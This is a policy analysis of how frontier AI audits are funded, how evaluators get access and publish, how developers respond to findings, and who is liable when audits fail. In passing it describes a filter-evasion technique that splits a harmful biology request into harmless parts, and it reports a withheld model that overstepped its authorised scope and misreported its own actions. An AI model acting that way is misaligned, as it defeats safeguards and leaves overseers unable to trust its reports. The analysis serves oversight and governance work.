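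Unequal fees can also make an auditor depend heavily on one client. Suppose an auditor's five frontier clients pay $2 million, $1 million, $1 million, $500,000 and $500,000 a year. The largest provides 40% of the total. To reduce that share to 15%, the auditor would need about $8.3 million a year from other work. To reduce it to 10%, it would need $15 million, three times what all five clients pay together.

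Large consulting and accounting firms could easily meet either limit, so the rule would favour them over specialists. Meeting it might not make them independent, because a small AI unit inside a large firm could get almost all its work from one developer, and its managers would know that their jobs depended on that client. A sensible limit would therefore apply to the unit as well as the firm.

Gujarat also shows that spreading an auditor's income across clients is not enough to ensure accurate reports. An audit team there could take up to 15 plants a year, so each plant provided only about 7% of a fully booked team's work, yet false reports were common. Duflo and colleagues explain that a reputation for leniency could help an auditor attract other clients as well as keep the current one. An auditor of frontier models known for harsh reports could lose future work from every developer, even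 if no single one was a large client.

### Who else could pay or choose

The case for charging developers for audits is that they create the risk and can afford the cost. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reports in a late-2025 comparison of developers' practices that Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators. These evaluators choose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's experts then rate the severity of the findings.

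Donors, rather than developers, can pay auditors. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This is enough to run a serious organisation without developers' fees, but donors can change their priorities, and they cannot make a developer cooperate.

If developers paid into a pooled fund, they would still bear the cost of audits, but no developer would directly pay the auditor reporting on it. Each developer would pay a fixed contribution, perhaps based on its revenue, and the fund would hire the auditors. Contributions would have to be compulsory or committed years ahead, because otherwise a developer could punish the fund by leaving. Developers should also not control the fund's board, because they could collectively favour lenient auditors.

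Having a regulator assign auditors would stop developers from choosing their own, which pooled funding alone does not do. The regulator could draw at random from a list of auditors with the right skills and no serious conflicts of interest. Developers could have the right to object on listed grounds, such as an auditor's poor security. The European Commission can already choose the experts for its own evaluations, whereas Illinois lets developers choose their annual auditor.

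Governments could also pay auditors directly, and to some extent already do. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it also receives funding from AISI. Unlike a donor, a government can require access by law, but it may have its own reasons to be lenient.

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays for harms the policy covers. That reason weakens when the possible harm is much greater than the policy's limit. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The insurer's expected loss is $100,000 a year, less than the estimated cost of even the most limited frontier audit. Society's expected loss is $5 million a year. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for checks on frequent, moderate harms. Some insurers have also asked governments to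 let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has acknowledged that the way it pays for evaluation is not ideal. On September 18, 2026, it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

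Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither yet exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic says it chose the firm because it understands how businesses use AI in practice.

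On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which says that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail this test because it uses Claude Code. A large customer has a reason to find out whether a product is safe, but a damaging report could embarrass a firm that has put the product at the centre of its own work and helps other companies adopt AI.

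In October, Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. Besides Accenture, it is working with METR and SecureBio, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

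METR passes the financial part of this test more clearly than Accenture does. The operational part is harder to pass for anyone working inside a company. Six METR employees use equipment and workspace that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require some redactions. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic required redactions to most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

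Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, the law and policy site that published the essay, summarises it as a call for further work to make evaluation of frontier AI meaningful, viable, effective and transparent. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

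Gyges argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. METR's critical reviews in May and November are some evidence that it will criticise Anthropic anyway, and it does not seem to have lost access over them. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions about risk both times, so nobody has yet seen how the company would respond to an embedded evaluator that rejected one.

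Anthropic could reduce these doubts without waiting for a law. Its planned $1 billion averages $200 million a year, enough to pay for 200 moderate-assurance audits a year at the lowest estimated price, far more than the whole industry needs. Anthropic could put some of this money in an independent trust that chose and paid the evaluators, and could guarantee them access for a fixed term regardless of their findings. The trust could start without contributions from other developers, as long as Anthropic could not take the money back. Anthropic might reasonably resist showing its secrets to people it had not chosen. A right to reject candidates for security reasons would address much of that concern, especially if the trust published how often Anthropic used it.

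## What developers do with findings

Guaranteed access and secure funding would make it easier for evaluators to report unfavorable findings, but a developer could still ignore them. As of December 2026, developers control almost every step between an outside evaluator's draft report and the decision to release a model.

### From draft to decision

Suppose an outside team finds, ten days before a release, that it can get past a model's biology filter by splitting a forbidden request into six harmless-looking parts.

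| Step | Who decides today | Main limit on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Factual check of the draft | The evaluator, after hearing the developer's corrections | The contract between them |
| Report to management and the board | The developer | From 2027, the board committees planned under the White House accord |
| Notice to a regulator | The developer, unless a legal duty applies | Reporting laws, which cover few findings of this kind |
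| Public version | The evaluator writes it, but the developer can often cut or block it | The contract |
| Repair | The developer | Its own safety framework |
| Retest | The developer | Usually none |
| Release, restriction or withholding | The developer | Its own framework, and government powers that mostly apply after release |

The factual check protects both sides, because the developer can often tell if the team tested an outdated checkpoint or mistook a fault in its own software for a weakness in the filter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic could then try to reproduce on early snapshots and on the final version. This can show whether a problem survived later training. But failing to reproduce a finding does not refute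 it, because the developer's staff may be worse at that kind of attack than the team that found the problem.

Unless the company has a firm rule, the staff who receive the finding decide how far up the company it goes. Companies' frameworks sometimes leave it unclear who has the authority to decide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A manager responsible for the launch date has a reason to describe the filter problem as minor. Under the White House accord, external auditors would report to a committee of the board, which should make it harder for a manager to play down a problem.

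A regulator may never hear about the finding, because nobody has been hurt and so it is not a critical safety incident under the three state laws. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would include any available report from the outside team in its Model Report to the AI Office. If the outside team works for AISI or CAISI, a government body knows about the problem from the start, but the developer still decides how to respond.

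With ten days left, the company probably can't retrain the model. It could adjust the filter, restrict the model to trusted customers, watch for accounts that use the technique, or accept the risk. A hurried repair may block only the exact prompts in the report, so splitting the request into seven parts would still work.

A retest needs new attacks, preferably from the team that found the problem. If the team makes 30 independent attempts on the new filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% under the 3/n rule. A repair that takes eight days leaves only two days for the retest, so the company has to delay the release or rely on a repair that nobody has tested properly.

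The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as the developer's own judgement, which depends partly on how it will deploy the model and on "the broader risk landscape". Considering deployment is sensible, since the same weakness matters less in a model with 50 vetted customers than in one with millions of anonymous users. But considering the broader landscape also lets a company argue that a release adds little risk because its rivals already sell something similar.

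### How often developers publicly respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looks for public evidence that companies and policymakers act on outside findings. The Belfer Center published it on November 18, 2026. It covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

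| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that they could track | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met their criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |

Each of the 211 findings had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard that was credible under developers' own published frameworks. Developers can't easily dismiss this standard, because they wrote the frameworks. It probably leaves out many everyday harms, such as discrimination, that the frameworks tend not to cover. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which reduces the danger of choosing criteria to fit a conclusion.

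A company response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding. A general promise to improve safety would not qualify, nor would a real fix that the company did not disclose, or disclosed without crediting the finding.

The study therefore can't detect private repairs, and this is its main limitation. The researchers found adequate public responses to 25 of the 179 significant findings. If companies also privately repaired a share s of the other 154, the true proportion with a response would be

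(25 + 154s)/179

The share of significant findings that companies adequately addressed is 14% if they made no private repairs, 57% if they privately repaired half of the other 154, and 100% if they repaired them all. The study's data fit any of these rates, but they do show that outsiders can confirm an adequate response to only about one significant finding in seven.

Publicising repairs makes companies look responsible, so if they fixed nearly every flaw auditors found, one might expect to see more announcements. But announcing a repair also means admitting to a flaw, and a detailed description can help attackers look for similar ones. A company may also fix a problem by accident when it trains its next model, without realising it.

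Some of the developers may not have known about a finding, or may have had little time to respond to it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists most of METR's recent model evaluations as partnerships with the developer, but METR did its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models without company involvement. One report came out in August 2026, less than four months before the study.

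The 86% excludes findings that never became public. Some of these led to repairs before release, and developers may have blocked publication of others. Including them could raise or lower the figure.

The researchers also found few documented responses from policymakers, with policy uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%) and binding action in only one case. This suggests that companies have faced little regulatory risk when they leave a published finding unanswered, although many of the relevant laws are new or not yet in effect.

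The Belfer Center researchers also compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent. American aviation has one such procedure. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

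A similar rule for AI would only require a developer to state whether it had fixed the problem, planned to fix it or disagreed with the finding. Developers would not have to accept every finding, since some will be wrong. OpenAI did something close to this when it published its responses to the outside assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss. If every company did this, researchers could replace the unknown s with a number.

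### Repairs that left a public trace

Outside testing has sometimes led developers to fix problems before release. AISI and CAISI have both found safety problems that developers then fixed. These cases don't show how often developers act on outside findings, because companies and evaluators are more likely to talk about a success than about a failure.

OpenAI credits feedback from the gpt-oss assessors with changes to the final version of its worst-case retraining test. The feedback improved the test rather than the model, which was still valuable because a weak test could have underestimated the risk of models that nobody can recall once they are released.

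OpenAI also included specialists' opinions on biological risk in its overall assessment before it released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The effect of those opinions is harder to determine. A panel that agrees with the company's existing plan may provide useful confirmation, but only the company knows whether it would have changed the plan if the panel had disagreed.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report led Anthropic to improve its written argument, after the model was already in public use. Anthropic later extended its internal monitoring. METR's advice to monitor more of the company's own use of Claude Code may have contributed to this, but so may the break-ins that Anthropic discovered after receiving the advice. The Belfer Center's rule on attribution avoids guessing in such cases, but misses some real influence.

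None of these examples includes a complete public record of an outside finding, the repair, and a retest by the team that found the problem. Such a record would be the best evidence that the system works. Evaluators inside a company are well placed to produce one, because the employee-like access that GovAI describes would let them watch the repair and repeat their test before release.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

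On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

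Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One concerned whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other how it reported what it had done during a task. The two failures are worse together than separately. A user can undo the damage when an agent exceeds its authority and honestly reports doing so, but may not know there is anything to undo if the agent also misreports what it did.

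OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, even though it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, when it withheld another model for its behaviour. It may have treated the two differently because a company can partly control a dangerous ability by filtering requests and restricting who may use the model. These measures are less useful against a model that oversteps during ordinary work for a legitimate customer.

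The decision shows that internal tests can lead a company to stop a release, even one planned for the following month. It is one of the clearest counterexamples to the view that commercial pressure always wins. But according to public accounts, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, so the case is little evidence of how the company would respond if an outside team raised them and its own staff disagreed.

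A company that withholds one model could have been lenient with several others, and nobody outside the company knows how many models with borderline results it has released. An auditor could compare all of the company's recent release decisions and check whether it set the pass mark for each test before seeing the results. The auditor could also check what happened to the withheld model, since staff may still be able to use a model that customers can't.

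OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. That could be enough time to correct a specific problem in training, or to train a model to pass two particular tests. An outside team with new versions of both tests could help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Who controls the published report

In late 2025, most developers that disclosed their publication terms could review or redact at least some of their outside evaluators' reports. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms from company documents and a survey.

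| Developer | Publication terms in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators could publish after the company's review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | No approval needed for independent tests of a released model; approval needed for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff wrote the reports from the evaluators' analyses and data |
| xAI | Evaluators could publish after the company's review and possible redaction |
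| Z.ai | Evaluators could publish without approval once the model was out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's terms let a tester avoid the approval process by repeating a test on the public version. This doesn't work if the test needed a version without safeguards, because the public never gets one. OpenAI also kept the final say over the contents of its system cards, although it asked evaluators to check its summaries of their findings for accuracy.

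The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get written approval before they publish or disclose their work. OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. A company needs the power to remove confidential information, but it can address a factual error by pointing it out, and readers could see both views if the evaluator disagrees. With a general right of approval, a company can use a dispute about accuracy to block a conclusion.

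In September 2026, both leading American developers promised to give up some of this control. Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

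The same sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5 (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. For firms that are new to its models, however, Anthropic still reviews and approves reports during an initial learning period. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over a report as a whole. By its account, it typically cuts only confidential details, and evaluators are free to tell readers when the cuts are substantial.

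The report is weak evidence about the final contracts because its sources are anonymous and the terms were still changing, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic's exception for new firms is especially important because those firms include Accenture, which Anthropic pays and which is also a major Anthropic customer. Accenture has more to lose from a dispute than METR does, so it is the evaluator that most needs a guaranteed right to publish.

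*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond particular clauses. Outside evaluation usually happens because a company invites or pays for it, and the company sets the terms either way. The paper warns that if this becomes normal, evaluation may serve developers more than the public. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the company can then find another evaluator or do without one.

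### Reasons to redact and reasons to disclose

The strongest reason for redaction is that some findings are dangerous to publish. If the outside team explained how it split its request into six parts, anyone could copy the technique until the developer fixed the filter. That risk mostly justifies delaying publication. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair them before publishing. The delay protects users during the repair, and the deadline gives the company a reason to finish. Details that would help someone make a weapon are different because they remain dangerous after the repair.

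Commercial secrecy is a weaker but still valid reason. A developer may have spent heavily on a training method that a rival could copy from one paragraph. Reuters reports that the companies worry that evaluators might take such information to competitors. Proposed precautions include having company employees observe evaluators at work and preventing evaluators based at one developer from working at another at the same time.

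Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may be less willing to describe a problem frankly if a colleague is watching the interview. A ban on working at two companies would be manageable if it applied to individuals, since an organisation could assign a separate team to each. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and specialist evaluators would become even more dependent on a single developer.

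Commercial secrets and evidence about risk can overlap, which leads to arguments and redactions, a source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, the best evidence that a model learned to deceive may be a description of how the company trained it. Both companies may also soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. A damaging finding could therefore be expensive even if it revealed no secrets, which gives investors a reason to want it published.

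Hidden cuts also make favourable reports less useful. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 models, and developers remove the finding from half of those reports. Readers then see 85 clean reports, of which 15, or 18%, omit a serious problem. They can't tell which 15, so they have to discount the other 70 too. Developers with safe models therefore benefit from a rule against hidden cuts.

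OpenAI's policy of letting evaluators disclose large cuts partly solves this. But a small cut can matter more than a large one, so evaluators should also say whether the missing material would make the model look more dangerous. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic at least know that the company required redactions to most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so they can decide whether to trust METR's judgement knowing that the published evidence is incomplete.

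Anthropic would prefer evaluators to see the secret evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. This would work well if there were agreed methods for reaching those conclusions, as there are in financial auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of assessing whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature for that. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has learned to game them. Cotra also argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement.

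Her argument applies more to some findings than to others. Whether a filter stopped 300 attacks is a fairly simple question, and readers can accept a trustworthy evaluator's answer without seeing every prompt. But competent experts disagree about whether a model has dangerous goals, so the evidence is often more useful to readers than the evaluator's conclusion. Findings about a model's goals are also the most likely to depend on raw reasoning, training details and internal records, which developers are most reluctant to publish.

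A reasonable contract would give the evaluator the final say over its conclusions and let the developer remove only listed kinds of information, such as instructions for weapons, unfixed weaknesses and specific trade secrets. Each cut would be marked and explained in the report. If the evaluator thought a cut concealed evidence of serious risk, a neutral reviewer with access to the full text could decide within days whether to allow it. The evaluator could also send the uncut version to a regulator with suitable security, which could then act on findings withheld from the public.

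## Liability and supervision of auditors and developers

A regulator that receives a full audit report still needs legal grounds to act on it. Those grounds depend on whether the auditor missed a danger it should have found, the developer misled the auditor, or the developer ignored a correct finding. As of December 2026, several laws allow penalties against developers, but almost no rules written for frontier AI hold auditors responsible for bad audits.

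Suppose that in 2028 a developer pays an auditor $1 million for the annual audit that Illinois requires. In its safety framework, the developer promises to run a filter against biological weapons wherever anyone can use its model. But the filter is off on a platform that contractors use. One contractor uses the model to help make a toxin and seriously injures 60 people with it.

| What went wrong | Possible consequences under existing or enacted law | Only proposed |
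|---|---|---|
| The auditor missed the danger | Contract claim by the developer; untested negligence suits by victims; discipline for licensed accountants | Loss of a federal licence; fines from an oversight body |
| The developer misled the auditor | Contract claim by the auditor; state penalties for misleading statements | Daily federal penalties for withholding records; rewards for whistleblowers |
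| The developer ignored a correct finding | Negligence suits by victims; state penalties if it broke its own framework; EU fines; shareholder suits against directors | Daily federal penalties; court orders to comply |

### If the auditor misses the danger

Suppose the developer gave the auditor a complete list of platforms, but the auditor tested only the main product. If the auditor had promised to check them all, the developer could sue for breach of contract. It might not recover much, because professional firms often limit their liability by contract. If the limit were equal to the $1 million fee, the developer could recover no more than that.

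The injured people have no contract with the auditor, so they would have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, that a competent auditor would have tested the platform, and that testing it would have prevented the attack. Since a New York ruling in 1931, American courts have often been reluctant to make careless accountants pay for strangers' financial losses. They are more willing to consider claims from people physically hurt after a careless safety inspection. It is unclear how a court would treat an auditor of frontier AI, especially without an agreed standard of competent work.

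The Illinois act would not help victims much. The version the state Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, applies civil penalties only to developers. It does not let private individuals sue over violations, although it preserves their rights under other laws. A licensed accountant could also face professional discipline for careless work, but machine-learning researchers usually aren't licensed.

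Larger damages would not necessarily make auditors more careful. Suppose an overlooked danger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a court would make the auditor pay half. The auditor's expected cost is $500,000, which is half of a $1 million fee. A large accounting firm might refuse the work. A small evaluator with $20 million in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $20,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may decline to examine the riskiest systems because their potential liability is out of proportion to their fees.

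The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. Its lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. The organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry it out. Representatives of both parties introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

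### If the developer misleads the auditor

Now suppose the developer's staff removed the contractor platform from the list before giving it to the auditor. The auditor could withdraw from the audit and sue if the contract required complete information. It would also have a good defence against a negligence claim, unless it had overlooked signs that the list was incomplete.

The Senate-passed text of the Illinois act bans misleading statements, whether or not they are public, so giving an auditor a false list could violate it. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes an exception for good faith. If the person who provided the list reasonably believed it was complete, the state might have to prove that someone else at the company knew it was not.

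Refusing to hand over a list at all might be harder to punish, because the act does not explicitly penalise withholding materials from an auditor. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without those materials was not the audit the law requires. The FRONTIER Act is clearer, because withholding records from a compliance auditor would violate a section that carries penalties of up to $1 million a day.

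But under the same bill, an honest verification organisation could unfairly lose its licence because a developer lied to it, even if no reasonable check would have uncovered the fraud. The bill's exception protects only organisations that found the problem. Congress could fix this by adding an exception for organisations that followed proper procedures and had no reason to suspect deception.

Someone also has to discover the lie, most likely an employee. Illinois will require large developers to let certain employees report serious dangers and violations anonymously, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The requirement covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who ran the contractor platform and noticed that it was missing from the list might not qualify. Brundage and colleagues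 suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal that a company has hidden something important from its auditors.

### If the developer ignores a correct finding

Finally, suppose the auditor reported that the filter was off, but the developer left it off for 90 days, during which the attack happened. The Illinois act does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The state could still seek a penalty because the developer broke its own framework, but probably not if the framework had promised filters only on "major public products".

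Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation, so 90 days of violations could cost a developer up to $90 million. A court could also order the developer to comply. These powers would make ignoring findings much more expensive, which matters because the Belfer Center study found no adequate public response to 86% of significant ones.

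The victims would have a stronger negligence claim in this case than in the other two, because the auditor's report would show that the developer knew about the danger and how to fix it. They would still have to prove that the model's help made a difference, and the developer could argue that the contractor's crime was the real cause.

A written warning can therefore be expensive for a developer that ignores it. Skadden suggests that companies consider a trial audit before Illinois requires one. This would give them time to fix problems, but it would also create a record of any they chose not to fix, so some may prefer not to do one.

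Shareholders could also sue the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, which allows such suits against directors who in bad faith ignore clear warnings or fail to set up any system for monitoring critical risks. These cases are hard to win, and any money normally goes to the company, not to the people the company harmed. The board committees planned under the White House accord would make it harder for directors to claim that nobody had told them about a risk.

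### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* attributes the audit failure to a conflict of interest, because Andersen was also Enron's consultant. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

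Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The case concerned the destruction of documents, not the quality of the audits. Andersen soon stopped auditing public companies, and it had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised one another through peer review. In July of that year, Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors of public companies and can fine them or bar them from this work. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. The law that created the board also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies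 they audit, and made it illegal for a public company's officers and directors to mislead its financial auditor. Frontier AI has no equivalent rule written specifically to protect safety auditors.

Andersen's collapse also shows the danger of having a severe punishment as the only option. It left four very large accounting firms, and closing another would have left many companies with little choice of auditor. Even fewer organisations can audit a frontier developer, so a regulator might hesitate to revoke a licence even when it should. A regulator could more easily use smaller penalties, such as fining the organisation, suspending one lead auditor, or requiring a second team to repeat the work.

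Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would risk similar leaks if its inspectors often moved to the organisations they inspected.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. This gives the agency access to expertise that it could not easily hire, but those employees work for the company that wants approval.

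The 737 MAX included software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn about the full change. The FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

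In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

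In this case, checks were delegated and the developer misled the people doing them. More expert inspectors might not have been enough, because they also needed to know that the design had changed. An AI developer could similarly give a model new permissions after the auditor had examined it. Requiring developers to tell auditors about material changes, with penalties for concealing them, would address this more directly than retesting the original version.

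In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA more control over the employees who do delegated work. It kept delegation, which suggests that legislators still considered it useful with closer supervision.

### A body to supervise AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would set standards, inspect auditors' work, and accredit auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could fine them or refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would have final approval of its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than government agencies do.

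One way to inspect an audit is to have a second team repeat it with the same access. If six developers each had one limited audit a year, repeating all six would cost about $1.8 million to $3.6 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Inspecting every audit might be affordable in such a small market, but it would be harder to find a second team with no ties to the first.

To protect the body from industry influence, Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single government controlled the body. This would help its standards gain acceptance abroad, but the governments might disagree about what to require or whom to punish.

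The FRONTIER Act would instead give the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with advice from expert panels. This could be quicker than creating a separate institution, since the official would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. But a new administration could change how strictly the official enforced them.

Until a government creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public reports on audit quality. These could measure, for example, how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A careless auditor might lose some clients after a bad report, but the report could also attract developers looking for a lenient auditor.

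### Who should get legal protection?

A "safe harbour" protects those who meet certain conditions from legal action. *Liability Rules and Standards*, by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that it can protect either AI companies or independent researchers. Protecting companies has quite different effects from protecting researchers.

Researchers need protection because the techniques they use to find flaws may violate companies' terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour. Company policies and the US Department of Justice give some protection to people who look for flaws in ordinary software, but people who test AI for safety lack comparable protection.

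The main objection to protecting people who test models is that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only people who test in good faith, responsibly disclose what they find and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer this protection in their own terms of service without waiting for a law.

Paid auditors also need legal protection, because a developer might sue over an honest report that damaged its sales or share price. But protecting auditors from suits by injured people as well would remove one of the few reasons they now have to be careful. It seems better to protect honest auditors from retaliation by developers and require them to carry insurance against claims by victims.

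Legal protection for audited developers is much more controversial. Supporters argue that it would encourage companies to accept voluntary audits and make the law more predictable. Without it, a developer that commissions an audit may create evidence against itself.

Protecting developers from liability when they pass an audit can weaken their incentive to make repairs. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents $15 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm would make the repair. If passing an audit removed 80% of its liability, the repair would save the developer only $3 million, and it would have a financial reason not to make it.

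An auditor could refuse to pass a developer until it made a needed repair. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A developer that found a lenient one would get legal protection as well as a favourable report. The essay instead recommends compulsory liability insurance, which would work best for harms small enough for an insurer to cover.

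A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 creates a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California considered stronger protection, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. That proposal failed, and SB 813, as signed in September, instead created an optional designation for auditors.

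OpenAI said in June 2026 that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, welcomes the principle but notes that the company did not define "severe risk" or explain how liability would work. Brundage and colleagues think the case for shielding developers from liability is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even best practices could not plausibly have prevented. In the toxin case, a working filter might have stopped the contractor, so the developer should not qualify for a shield.

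### Enforcement in 2026

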